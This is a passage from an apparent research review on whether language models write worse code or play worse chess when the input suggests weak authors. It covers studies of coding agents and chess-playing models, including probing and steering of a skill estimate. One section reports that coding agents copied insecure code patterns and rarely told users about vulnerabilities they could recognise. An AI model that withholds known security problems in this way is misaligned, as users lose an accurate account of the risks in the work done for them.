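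I think the best explanation for the lower scores is that these lines were harder to write. The researchers chose lines that a programmer had got wrong, and such lines are likely to be tricky. They matched the comparison lines by type, such as a loop or an "if" statement, but not by difficulty. The lower scores are weak evidence for quality inference, because the models were never given the faulty line and nothing suggests that the code above it was unusually bad.

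Training can also cause bugs, even when the prompt shows no sign of poor quality. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and identified the quality and diversity of training data as a key influence on how often models write bugs. A model that has learned to treat a wrong method as normal may use it even when the prompt seems to come from an expert.

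### Coding agents in messy repositories

Programmers now often use coding agents, models that can search through a project, edit its files and run its tests. An agent may read thousands of lines of other people's code before it writes any, and it then reads its own earlier mistakes too. If quality inference were strong in these agents, they should do worse in badly written projects.

The best-controlled test so far, in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026), found no such effect on whether the code worked. It used six pairs of repositories (collections of a project's files). The two versions in each pair behaved the same way, but one was much messier, with problems such as duplicated logic, unused code and overlong functions. In three pairs, AI agents made the messy version from a clean repository, and in the other three they made the clean version from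 a messy one.

Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in a clean version of the repository and ten times in a messy one. It passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean repositories and 92.1% in the messy ones. In the clean repositories, it used 7–8% fewer tokens and went back to files it had already edited 34% less often. In one task, the clean version had split two functions of several hundred lines into smaller named parts, so the agent could search for the part it needed, and it used 35% fewer input tokens.

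This design controls for difficulty unusually well, because the agent had to add the same feature to programs that did the same thing. Messy code is harder to navigate, but that should have lowered the scores in the messy repositories, not hidden a drop. Both authors work for SonarSource, which makes the software they used to measure cleanliness, so they had no obvious commercial reason to want this result.

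Trivedi and Schmitt tested only one model, and its scores were high enough that a small effect could be hard to see. The difference also varied between repositories, from 6.5 percentage points in favour of the messy version to 5 points in favour of the clean one. More importantly, messy code can still be correct. Both versions passed their tests, so a model that imitated the messy project's programmers might write ugly code that works. The study didn't measure whether the agent's own code was messier in the messy repositories, which is where I would expect quality inference to show up first.

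In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) did find a difference for weaker models. They rated 5,000 working Python programs from programming contests with CodeHealth, a score for how easy code is for people to understand and maintain. They then asked models to tidy up the programs without changing what the code did.

| Model | Still worked, healthy code | Still worked, unhealthy code |
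|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 80.7% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 96.2% | 94.8% |

All five mid-sized models in the study, including the first two in the table, broke unhealthy programs significantly more often than healthy ones. The differences for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code weren't statistically significant, but the researchers tested these two on only 1,000 programs and could have missed a small effect.

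Borg and colleagues used only programs of 60 to 120 lines, which partly controls for size, but they didn't match the programs by problem difficulty. Tangled programs may solve harder problems. They also need bigger changes to tidy up, which gives a model more chances to break something. So the results don't show that the mid-sized models wrote worse code because they inferred that the original programmer was careless.

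The study provides some evidence against unfamiliar input as the explanation. The researchers measured each mid-sized model's perplexity, which is higher when a model finds a text harder to predict. Perplexity differed very little between healthy and unhealthy programs, and the direction of the difference varied between models. These are averages, though, and could hide a few confusing lines.

*CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) also does not fully account for difficulty. It covers 465 code changes written by agents, and its main analysis adjusts for the number of changed lines but not for the size of the files the agents had to read. Long files may both be less healthy and take more tokens to review.

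Coding agents appear to do worse work when the existing code contains a flaw they can reuse. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents wrote substantially less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure. This happened mainly when the insecure pattern was relevant to the task, and most of the new vulnerabilities were of the same types as the old ones. Copying explains this better than the idea that agents infer the quality of the code and match it, because an agent that expected a careless programmer should also make unrelated mistakes.

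In 75.0–78.8% of their explanations, the agents said they were following similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of why it did something may be wrong, but these explanations fit the pattern of mistakes. A project's owners usually want its conventions followed, so agents may have learned to follow them too readily.

The agents could recognise the vulnerabilities when they reviewed the code afterwards, but rarely warned users about them when they finished the task. A security test in an insecure project could therefore accurately reflect the code an agent will write there, but understate what the agent knows about security. Asking for a separate security review is an easy way to use some of that knowledge.

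## Chess games that begin with bad or implausible moves

A bug in an unfinished program can change what the right next line is, which made some of the code experiments hard to interpret. Chess largely avoids this problem because the best move depends almost entirely on the current position. An experimenter can therefore reach the same position through a sensible game or an absurd one and compare what a model plays next.

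Most of these experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so it isn't strictly a base model, but it continues plain text instead of taking turns in a chat. Users soon found that it could play chess about as well as a decent club player.

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini describes a method for playing chess against a language model in *Playing chess with large language models* (2023). The user writes the game so far in PGN, the standard text format for chess games. A PGN record starts with a header that gives the players' names, their ratings and the result, followed by the numbered moves, as in "1. e4 e5". The model predicts the next piece of text, which is its move. A program then adds the opponent's reply and sends the whole record back to the model. The model never sees a board, so it has to work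 out the position from the list of moves every time.

Carlini's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with Elo ratings (a measure of playing strength) of 2900 and 2800. The model played a few thousand moves, and none were illegal. It came closest to an illegal move when an opponent castled on the king's side, which PGN writes as "O-O". Because the model was completing a text, it treated the opponent's move as unfinished and added "-O", which changed the move to "O-O-O", or castling on the queen's side.

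### A joke opening

Carlini also gave the model the moves 1. e4 e5 2. Ke2, with the same two player names. White's second move exposes the king, gives up the right to castle, and blocks the queen and a bishop. Black should respond by developing its other pieces, but the model played Ke7, which makes the same mistake.

Carlini guesses that people mostly play Ke2 as a joke and that their opponents often join in, as in a game between Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura. Ke7 would then be a likely reply, though a terrible move. The model could predict it by inferring that the game is a joke, without lowering its estimate of either player's skill, because grandmasters also play Ke2 as a joke. In the mixture formula, the first factor depends on the text so far as well as on the author's quality, so a high rating in the header does little to make Ke7 less likely. Carlini's header also recorded the game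 as a draw, which is consistent with a joke.

Copying Ke2 would also produce Ke7, its mirror image, so this one position can't show whether the model is copying White's move or matching its quality. But the model is unlikely to have lost track of the board after three moves, so it does sometimes play much worse than it can.

### One position, two histories

Carlini's other test used several thousand puzzles from Lichess, a free chess website. Each puzzle is a position from a real game, and the player has to find the winning or saving moves. The puzzle database stores only the position, so Carlini looked up the original games and gave the model their moves. The model passed a puzzle only if it found every move of the solution, and an illegal move counted as a failure. It solved one puzzle rated 2600 with a queen capture that looks like a blunder, but missed some trivial ones.

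He then used a program called proofgame to find a different legal sequence of moves that led to the same position. These histories were very implausible. In one, a player promotes a pawn to a knight, then gives it away, and also leaves the queen where a pawn can take it. The model did only about half as well with histories like this.

Both versions of a puzzle have the same solution and are equally hard for anyone who can see the board. *Chessformer* (2026) explains that a full description of the position, including castling rights and repeated positions, contains everything about earlier play that matters under the rules. Leela, an ordinary chess engine that uses a neural network, receives the last eight positions, but *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that its output usually didn't depend much on the earlier ones. A version retrained to ignore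 history played equally well.

The move history is more useful to a model that predicts people's moves. *Chessformer* points out that players follow plans and reveal weaknesses, so their earlier moves can help predict later ones. *Otter* (2026), a model of human play, has a component that looks for patterns in each player's behaviour over the last 20 moves.

Carlini offers two explanations for the drop. The model may predict weak moves because the strange moves suggest that the players are weak, which would be quality inference. Or the strange moves may be unfamiliar input that makes the model track the pieces less accurately.

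Like any random mistakes, the strange moves are unfamiliar and also suggest weak players, so his test can't show which of the two affected the model's play. Counting the model's illegal moves separately from its legal but wrong ones would have helped. Many illegal moves would suggest that the model had lost track of the board, while tempting mistakes of the kind weak players make would suggest that it had inferred that the players were weak.

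Memorization might also explain part of the drop. Lichess games are public, so the model's training data may include some of the originals, and the real history could then help it recall the next move. An absurd history would remove this help. But memorization can't explain most of the model's chess ability, because the model also played well in positions that Carlini believed had never appeared online.

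The drop may also be smaller than it sounds, because the model had to find every move of a solution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a real history the model finds each move of a three-move solution 80% of the time, and so solves about 51% of such puzzles. If the rate for each move falls by a fifth, to 64%, it solves about 26%, or roughly half as many.

### What the header changes

A model that estimates skill from the moves should also be able to use the ratings in the header. Carlini thought his header made little difference, but he didn't test this. Mathieu Acher, another computer scientist, tested it in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023).

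Acher collected 878 games by four OpenAI models. In 439 of them, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played the chess engine Stockfish, which he had weakened to levels between about 1300 and 2000 Elo. His main header described a world championship game between Carlsen, rated 2885, and Ian Nepomniachtchi, rated 2812. For 99 games he replaced it with a shorter header for a tournament in Rennes, between "MVL, Magnus", rated 2737, and "Ivanchuk, Ian", rated 2612.

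Acher estimated the model's strength at 1750 Elo, give or take 50, which he thought would place it in the top 15% of Lichess players at fast chess. With any game containing illegal output counted as a loss, the model's rating was 1742 with the main header and 1752 with the altered one. He concluded that no special header makes the model play much better.

Both headers named players rated above 2600, so both indicated grandmaster-level play. Acher didn't try a header with two players rated 1000, which would have been a much better test of whether the model infers playing strength from the text. By a rough calculation, a rating estimate from 99 games could also be off by about 70 points in either direction.

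The way Acher chose moves may also have hidden an effect. In all the games with the altered header, he took the model's most probable move, so worse moves could have become more probable without changing which move was played. The model gives worse moves a fair amount of probability, and its rating fell to 1519 when Acher allowed more randomness.

Even when the game's header gave Carlsen's name and a rating of 2885, the model played more than 1,000 points below that level. Most of this gap is probably due to a lack of ability, though some of it could come from the model reading its own earlier mistakes in the game record.

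A few months earlier, *ChessGPT* (2023) had also found that the rating stated in the prompt had little effect on language models' scores for choosing moves. This may be because the models, which were trained on chess games and writing about chess, had learned an average style of play for all levels.

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested how well GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct predicts human moves, using Carlini's header on fast games from Lichess. The model's move matched the human player's 53.7% of the time, although few of these players were close to Carlsen's level.

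Siu and Istead (2026) came closest to running the missing test in *UniMaia*. They gave one model positions from human games, with a header that either named Carlsen and Kasparov or listed the actual players' ratings and the time limit.

| Games | Moves matched, grandmaster header | Moves matched, actual ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fast games on Lichess | 53.0% | 54.0% |
| Lichess games at 900–1100 Elo | 43.4% | 44.6% |
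| Tournament games played in person | 55.3% | 55.1% |

The second header, which gave the true ratings, helped by about one percentage point in the Lichess games and not at all in the tournament games. This result is consistent with the model making slight use of the ratings. But the header also left out the famous names and added the time limit, so the ratings may not be responsible.

A small effect here isn't strong evidence against quality inference either. A beginners' game already contains beginners' moves, so a rating adds little for a model that estimates skill from the moves. On the games at 900–1100 Elo, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct matched far more of the players' moves under the grandmaster header than a version of Leela did (32.5%). The weak moves may have outweighed the header, or a model that plays at 1750 Elo may resemble a beginner more than a top engine does. Siu and Istead measured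 agreement with people, not strength, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Random first moves

Acher ran more experiments but couldn't reproduce earlier results suggesting that GPT models fail when a chess game starts with random moves, and he reports that those results were inconclusive. Such a failure would have meant that the models relied on familiar openings and couldn't follow an unusual game. Gary Marcus had shared the original experiment on Twitter in September 2023. The tweet soon disappeared, and Paul Calcraft, with whom Acher discussed the experiments, posted a retraction and clarification.

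Acher then played ten random moves at the start of each of 73 games and let GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct and Stockfish continue. The model made one illegal move in each of two games (2.7%) and none in the other 71. After an ordinary opening, about 1.4% of its games contained an illegal move, not counting formatting errors and apparent resignations, but the sample is too small to show a real increase.

So random openings don't stop the model from playing legally. The games are much weaker evidence of how well it played, because the random moves usually gave one side a clear advantage, so Acher didn't calculate a rating. Checking each of the model's moves with a strong engine would have avoided this problem, because a player can choose good or bad moves even in a lost position.

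Zhang and colleagues tested legality more precisely with their own model, Allie, which they trained on 91 million Lichess games. In games of entirely random moves, Allie's top choice was legal in 99.9% of positions. When its king was in check, this fell to 96.6%, compared with 100% in human games. A player in check has few legal moves, so a small error in tracking the pieces is more likely to produce an illegal move. A model could therefore track the board slightly inaccurately in many random games and still make legal moves nearly all the time.

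### An opponent that moves at random

Acher also had GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct play 61 games against a program that picked its moves at random. In the 45 games with no illegal output, the model won 44 and drew one by repetition. These games lasted 14 moves on average, so the record usually contained many bad moves by the end.

The model clearly didn't play as badly as its opponent. But the result is a poor measure of any smaller decline, because even a player rated far below 1750 would beat a random mover almost every time. Also, only the opponent's moves were bad, so a model that estimates each player's skill separately would have no evidence that its own side was weak, whereas both sides played absurdly in Carlini's invented histories.

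None of the illegal output in the other 16 games was an impossible move. In 13 of them, the model started to promote a pawn but didn't name the new piece, writing "hxg8=" instead of "hxg8=Q". In the other three, it started to write a comment. A player who is about to promote a pawn is usually winning, so the model was probably doing well in many of these games.

Illegal output in the ordinary games against Stockfish was also misleading. It appeared in 70 of the 439 games, but in 49 of these the model wrote "1-0", meaning that White had won, instead of a move. The model was playing Black in 48 of the 49, and when Acher checked those games with Stockfish, White had a forced checkmate or a large advantage in 44. He sees some merit in calling this resignation, but leans towards an accident of text completion. Both of his headers also gave the result as "1-0", so the model was ending the record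 with the result already in the header.

The model's rating depends on how one counts games with illegal output. If one leaves them out, the model appears stronger as Black (1809) than as White (1725), because this removes many of its losses as Black. If one counts them as losses, it is weaker as Black (1671) than as White (1715).

Acher's other three models had much more trouble with legality:

| Model | Games with illegal output against Stockfish | Against the random mover |
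|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 70 of 439 (16%) | 16 of 61 (26%) |
| GPT-4 | 30 of 94 (32%) | 26 of 85 (31%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 28 of 30 (93%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| text-davinci-003 | 51 of 52 (98%) | 21 of 21 (100%) |

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo are chat models, and text-davinci-003 is an older completion model. GPT-4's errors against Stockfish were nearly all impossible moves. GPT-4 had illegal output in about the same share of games against Stockfish and the random mover, although Acher thought the random mover caused it particular difficulties. Its games against the random mover were probably shorter, so it may have made more errors per move in those games.

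Acher estimated GPT-4's strength at about 1300 Elo and took this as evidence that training for chat makes a model worse at chess. But the low rating may be partly due to the chat format. Willison (2024) summarises tests by the blogger Dynomight, who got GPT-4o, a later chat model, to play almost as well as GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Showing GPT-4o three examples of positions with valid moves helped, as did having it repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own. So a chat model's score under an ordinary prompt can understate how well it can play.

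### Legal moves and good moves

The model coped with strange moves in the random openings but did badly after them in Carlini's puzzles. These results need not conflict, because the random openings tested whether its moves were legal and the puzzles tested how well it played. A player who is wrong about the position of one pawn can still make legal moves for a long time, but may fail a puzzle that depends on that pawn.

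Acher's results make it unlikely that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct completely loses track of the board after strange moves. It could still get some details of the position wrong, and Allie's errors in check suggest that this can happen. Carlini's histories may also have been harder to follow than ten random moves, because they were strange all the way to the puzzle. Quality inference remains a reasonable explanation for at least part of the drop, but none of these experiments confirms it. More direct evidence would have to come from a model's internals. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) looks for an estimate of the players' skill in a small chess model's activations.

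None of the later studies repeated Carlini's comparison of two histories for one position. A better version would give the model the current position along with the history, so that it didn't have to work out the board from the moves. If an absurd history still led to worse moves, confusion about the board would be a much less likely cause. *ChessArena* (2025) found that withholding the move history changed language models' results by only 1–5%, but these were the real histories of the games.

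The experiment should also include clumsy games like those real beginners play, and headers with both low and high ratings. Beginners' games are evidence of weak players but are still familiar to the model. If these games and low ratings each led the model to play worse but still legal moves, the best explanation would be that it infers the players' skill and matches it.

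## A small chess model that estimates the players' skill

The experiments on GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct could show only which moves the model played, because OpenAI does not let outsiders see the model's activations. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained his own chess models. This let him look inside them for an estimate of the players' skill, change that estimate, and see whether the models played differently.

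*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* describes two GPT-style networks, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Karvonen trained both to predict the next character in the records of 16 million Lichess games. The records began with the first move and included no names or ratings, so the moves were the only evidence of the players' skill.

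The models had no other information about the rules, but 99.8% of the larger model's moves were legal. The models weren't replaying memorised games. Karvonen checked 100 randomly chosen games, and by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data.

An estimate of skill is probably most useful for predicting weak players' moves. *Chessformer* found that seeing earlier positions improved a network's predictions mostly in low-rated games, and that the benefit shrank steadily as ratings rose. Weak players' moves are harder to predict from the board alone, so clues about the player help more.

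### Reading skill from the activations

At each layer, Karvonen's networks represent each character of the game as 512 numbers, called activations. To score each possible label, a linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds the results. It outputs the label with the highest score.

Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's exact rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215. Most of the games were between players rated 1550 to 1900, so even a poor guess was usually close.

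He then gave the probe an easier task, which produced a clearer result. It had to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050, with players in between left out. It was right 90.5% of the time with the larger model and 88.6% with the smaller one. With untrained networks of the same two sizes, the figures were 69.3% and 70.2%. An untrained network has learned nothing about chess, but its activations still contain some information about the text, which a probe can use. The 90.5% should therefore be compared with 69.3%, not with the 50% expected from guessing.

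Karvonen also trained probes to read which piece, if any, stood on each square. In the larger model they got 99.6% of squares right, compared with 74.7% in the untrained network. These board probes worked best at layer 12 of 16, while the skill probe worked best at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the position and some possible moves while separately estimating skill, then uses the skill estimate to help select a move. This would fit the mixture formula well, but a probe's accuracy can't confirm that the network works this way.

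### Adding and subtracting the skill vector

To test whether the skill estimate affects the moves, Karvonen averaged the activations from 2,000 games by high-rated players and from 2,000 games by low-rated players, again between turns 25 and 35. He subtracted the low average from the high one. The result is a skill vector, a list of 512 numbers for each layer. He then changed the activations as the model played:

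x' = x + αp

Here x stands for the original activations, p for the skill vector and x' for the new activations. The number α sets the size of the change. A positive α moves the activations towards those typical of strong players' games, and a negative α towards those typical of weak players' games.

For the larger model, the best positive setting was an α of 0.1 at layers 11 to 15, applied at every character of the game. Each layer's output carries over into the next, so these five small additions add up to very roughly half the average difference between strong and weak players' games. When the additions were too large, the models wrote illegal moves and random characters. Karvonen therefore made sure that over 98% of moves stayed legal.

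The models played 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at level 0, which has a rating of about 1300. A draw counted as half a win. Some games started normally and others started with 20 random moves. (This probably means ten by each player, because result files in his code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, have "10_random_moves" in their names.)

| Model and start | Unchanged | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
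|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The random moves cost the larger model 52.9 percentage points, and the skill vector won back 26.5 of them:

(43.2 − 16.7) / (69.6 − 16.7) = 26.5 / 52.9 ≈ 50%

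For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 15.6 / 33.9, or about 46%. Win rates are a slightly uneven scale for this, since going from 16% to 26% takes a bigger improvement in play than going from 45% to 55%. Converting them to Elo differences gives similar shares, about 55% for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

The vector also helped a little after a normal start, by 2.7 points in the larger model and 5.2 in the smaller. Some of the gain after random moves may come from this same general benefit. Subtracting it lowers the recovered share to 45% for the larger model and 31% for the smaller. The larger model's result holds up well, but the smaller model's is noticeably weaker.

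Karvonen has a plausible explanation for the small gain after a normal start. The average rating in the training games was 1,690, which is above the level at which either model could play. A model that predicts an average player's moves is already using nearly all its chess skill, so raising its estimate of the player's skill can't help much.

The gain after random moves is the most important result. Karvonen didn't retrain the model, and he added the same vector in every position, so the vector couldn't indicate which move was good. The network must already have been able to find the better moves, so its 16.7% win rate was a serious underestimate of its capability.

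The effect of subtracting the vector is less informative, because almost any disturbance can make a network play worse. At a 98% rate of legal moves, a model that makes 40 moves in a game has about a 55% chance of attempting at least one illegal move. Some of the losses may have come more from such errors than from imitating a weak player.

Karvonen also built a skill vector by subtracting the probe's weights for "low skill" from its weights for "high skill". With this vector, the best win rates after random moves were 42.2% for the larger model and 24.7% for the smaller one. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on using one particular method to build the vector.

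### Whether the model inferred weak players

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about the same experiments, Karvonen (2024) compares the random openings to the nonsense questions people had asked GPT-3. His explanation is quality inference. Because 20 random moves suggest weak players, an accurate predictor should continue with legal but weak moves.

The size of the drop is compatible with quality inference. A 16.7% win rate corresponds to a rating of about 1,020, while after a normal start the larger model played at about 1,440, some 250 points below the average player in its training data. If it always fell short by the same amount, it would play at 1,020 when predicting players rated about 1,270, and Lichess has many players at that level. This is only a rough check, since Lichess and Stockfish ratings are on different scales. Quality inference couldn't explain the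 model playing worse than everyone in its training data, but a drop of this size doesn't require that.

Karvonen also ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings. It labelled White as low skill in 99.4% of them.

This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe had only two labels, both learned from ordinary games. A linear probe with two labels splits all possible activations with a flat boundary, so the activations from a bizarre game have to fall on one side or the other. If bizarre games all shift the activations in roughly the same direction, nearly all of them will get the same label, possibly "low", even if the network has made no estimate of the players' skill.

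The probe classified ordinary players correctly only around 90% of the time, so random openings looked more clearly "low" than many games by real weak players. Very bad play could explain this, but so could unfamiliar input that landed far on the low side of the boundary by chance.

A probe with a third label for random openings would show whether these games look like weak players' games or form a group of their own. Another useful test would be to run the probe on games in which strong players deliberately chose odd openings. If it classified those players as weak too, it would be responding at least partly to the strangeness of the openings.

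The skill vector's success is better evidence than the 99.4%, because the vector changed how the model played. In the blog post, Karvonen calls it "very strong evidence" that the models were predicting low-skill players. That seems a little too strong, because players above 2050 and below 1550 also tend to reach different kinds of positions. The vector might therefore shift the activations away from messy positions as well as from weak players, and either change could help after a random opening.

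*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* shows why such experiments need a second direction for comparison. In a chess network with 270 million parameters, it found a direction for pinned pieces, which can't move because they shield their king from attack. Changing the activations along this direction altered the network's evaluations. But an equally strong change along a placebo direction, which tracked any alignment between a king and a rook, bishop or queen, had a larger effect. The placebo was a distinct direction, nearly at right angles to the first.

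Karvonen's result is harder to get by accident than the pin study's, in which the recommended move rarely changed. An arbitrary change is much more likely to make a network play worse than to raise its win rate from 17% to 43%. Still, adding a vector of the same length for some unrelated property would have been an easy and useful check.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on Lichess games and report that its internal state is "path independent", meaning that it depends on the position and not on the moves that led there. If this held exactly, the state could not include an estimate of the players' skill based on their earlier moves. But the finding is statistical, so a small part of the activations could still differ between histories, and Karvonen's vector was itself a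 fairly small change.

Running the skill probe on pairs of games like those in Carlini's move-order test could settle this. The games in each pair reach the same position, one through a real history and the other through an absurd one. If the probe's skill estimate differed between them, the position alone couldn't explain the difference. The next step would be to check whether adding the skill vector made the model's moves equally good after both histories.

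### Stockfish against Stockfish

A reader of Karvonen's work raised a different objection, that the lopsided positions random moves create might push any two players' results towards 50%. In that case, the 43.2% win rate might be nearly as good as anyone could expect.

This objection can't explain the original drop, because the larger model fell far below 50%, and the smaller one was already at about 50% before it fell to 15.7%. But it does affect the share of the drop that the vector recovered. Suppose a player who wins 69.6% of games from a normal start could win only 60% after random moves. The larger model's drop would then count as 43.3 points instead of 52.9, and the vector would have recovered 61% of it.

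Karvonen tested the objection by having Stockfish play itself at different levels, with 5,000 games in each condition and a margin of error of about one percentage point:

| Match | Normal start | 20 random moves | 40 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 against level 0 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 77.9% |
| Level 15 against level 9 | 65.5% | 72.8% | 67.5% |

The figures are the stronger side's win rates. Level 2 did equally well against level 0 with and without 20 random moves, so the random moves don't generally push results towards 50%. More oddly, 20 random moves helped the stronger side in the second match.

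The stronger side always played White, and Karvonen suggests that a random position may favour whoever moves first. That advantage could hide some pull towards 50%, so swapping colours in half the games would have been better. The result is still good evidence that the openings alone didn't cause the model's collapse.

The control doesn't rule out that a network trained on human games tracks every piece correctly but plays badly because it has learned few useful patterns for such a strange position. Stockfish doesn't depend much on having seen similar positions before, because it reads the board directly and searches ahead. A better comparison would be a network trained on the same human games but given only the current board. It would get the same odd positions, but without the random moves it could not use them to estimate the players' skill and would not need to work out the board from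 them.

### The unrecovered half

In the blog post, Karvonen says it is hard to tell why the vector didn't restore the rest of the model's performance. The vector may have been too crude, since it was the same in every position and α had to stay small enough to avoid gibberish. A more precise change might recover more. Weak play can hide a lot of chess knowledge. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found that a model given a low skill rating as input still represented threats that its moves didn't address.

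The model may also have struggled with unfamiliar input, either because it lost track of the pieces or because it tracked them correctly but judged the position badly. The most useful measurement would be the accuracy of the board probes after random openings. If they were as accurate as in normal games, the model probably hadn't lost track of the pieces. If they were less accurate, one could check whether the model still played badly in positions where the probes got every square right.

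The measurement should cover accuracy on whole boards as well as on single squares, because 99.6% accuracy per square means about one error for every four positions on a 64-square board. It should also include games with and without the skill vector. If the vector made the board probes more accurate, part of its benefit would have come from better tracking of the pieces and not from a higher estimate of the players' skill.

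*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) comes closest to this measurement. Walker and Lyons trained networks to write out the full position after every move of 10 million human games, then tested them on new human games and on equally long games of random moves. An answer counted as correct only if every detail was right, including castling rights and move counters.

| Size of network | Exact positions, human games | Exact positions, random games |
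|---|---|---|
| About 18 million parameters | 99.85–99.94% | 92.51–98.06% |
| About 40 million parameters | 99.95–99.99% | 96.60–99.03% |

The ranges cover four network designs. Random moves made the positions harder to track, but even the worst of the larger networks was wrong only 3.4% of the time, which seems too little to explain the missing half of Karvonen's win rate. The comparison isn't exact. Walker and Lyons trained their networks directly on the correct positions, and a model that learns only to predict the next character may track the board less well. But Karvonen's games had only 20 random moves, which should make them easier to follow than games that are random throughout.

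Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, used a next-token predictor much closer to Karvonen's model. It had 86 million parameters and was trained on 16 million Lichess games. Against an opponent that moved at random, 10.7% of its games contained an illegal move when they began with 10 moves from the training data. The share rose to 24.4% after 20 random opening moves and 49.5% after 60.

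But the result depended heavily on the opponent. When the opponent played the moves that the model itself rated most probable, 28.7% of games contained an illegal move after the ordinary opening and only 20.3% after 20 random moves. The figure rose above its starting level only after 60 random moves, when it reached 35.1%. An opponent that keeps moving at random makes the positions increasingly unusual, while sensible moves may lead back to more familiar ones. Stockfish at level 0 plays weakly but not randomly, so Karvonen's games probably fell in between. An increase in illegal moves is therefore unlikely to explain most of the missing half, though the model could still have misplaced pieces without making an illegal move.

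These experiments also raise doubts about whether a board probe is the right tool. In one test, Balogh and Jelasity chose the opponent's moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. When the model then played an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. So the probe's board was usually accurate enough to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. They conclude that the board a probe reads has little influence on the moves in most of their models.

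This conclusion may depend on where they placed the probe. They read the board from the last layer, where Karvonen had found that changes had almost no effect. He deleted a piece from the smaller model's internal board, usually one it was about to move, and checked whether the model's moves would be legal without that piece. With no deletion, 41% were legal. Deleting the piece at layer 5 of 8 raised this to 85.5%, but deleting it at layer 8 raised it only to 42.5%. The network had apparently already computed its move by then, so the board information left in the last layer no longer had much effect.

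In the larger model, changes across several middle and late layers brought the figure to 92%. Davis and colleagues reached 88% with similar edits to their own network. So the representation of the board in the earlier layers affects the moves, and probes used to test board tracking after random openings should be placed there.

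## Chess benchmarks that use a random opponent

Karvonen used random openings to see whether they would make a model play worse. Other chess tests contain random moves only because their designers wanted an easy opponent. A program that picks legal moves at random plays worse than almost any person, so a model that can't beat it looks very bad at chess. But if random moves also lead a model to play badly, the program is harder for the model to beat than its weak moves suggest.

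Maxim Saplin, an independent researcher, built a benchmark in which a language model plays Black in 30 games against a program that plays random moves. At each turn, the prompt describes the model as a professional chess player and gives it three commands, which show the board, list the legal moves or make a move. The model loses if it makes too many errors in one turn, and the game is a draw if it reaches 200 moves, counting both sides.

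In Saplin's first results, no language model won a game, and most draws came from reaching the move limit. Stockfish beat the random program every time, in 32 moves on average. When the random program played itself, White won 10.5% of the games, and Saplin concluded that language models do worse than random players. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the models played Black. But a player who wins 10.5% of the time has only about a 4% chance of winning none of 30 games, so bad luck can't explain why every model failed.

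The models played as if they had no goal of winning, and Saplin wondered whether the list of legal moves in his test had reduced chess to picking an item from a list.

### The dispute over the random opponent

In January 2025, Cole Wyeth asked on the forum LessWrong whether language models had advanced the state of the art in any game. One commenter brought up the benchmark, on which OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview had by then won 47% of its games, more than any other model. Most models had drawn most of their games.

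Another commenter doubted that this showed the models were weak at chess, because OpenAI had reported training its models on a very large collection of games. The commenter suspected that the random moves were "not neutral" and spoiled the "implied persona". The commenter said yes when asked whether this meant that a model infers from an opponent's dumb moves that its own moves should be dumb too. This explanation is quality inference with an extra step, in which the model goes from the opponent's skill to its own.

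Whether that step makes sense depends on who plays whom in the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all players are weak and that nine in ten games are between players of the same class. If the opponent is clearly weak, the model's side has a 90% chance of being weak too. But suppose that a strong player easily beats the random program in nine in ten games involving one. If the opponent's moves look random, the model should then predict good moves for its own side.

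The commenters disagreed about which of these is closer to the truth. One expected the training data to contain many games in which a good chess program beats a random one, since programmers use random players as a baseline. The sceptic couldn't remember ever seeing a record of random play. A quick search found one game on Reddit, in which a person beat a random program, but a few more minutes turned up no others. The first commenter conceded that the sceptic might be right. Nobody had searched a real training set, so neither side had much evidence.

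*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (OpenAI, 2023) states in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, but only games with players rated 1800 or higher. This is the best evidence about the training data, and the sceptic cited it as a reason to expect strong play and few random games.

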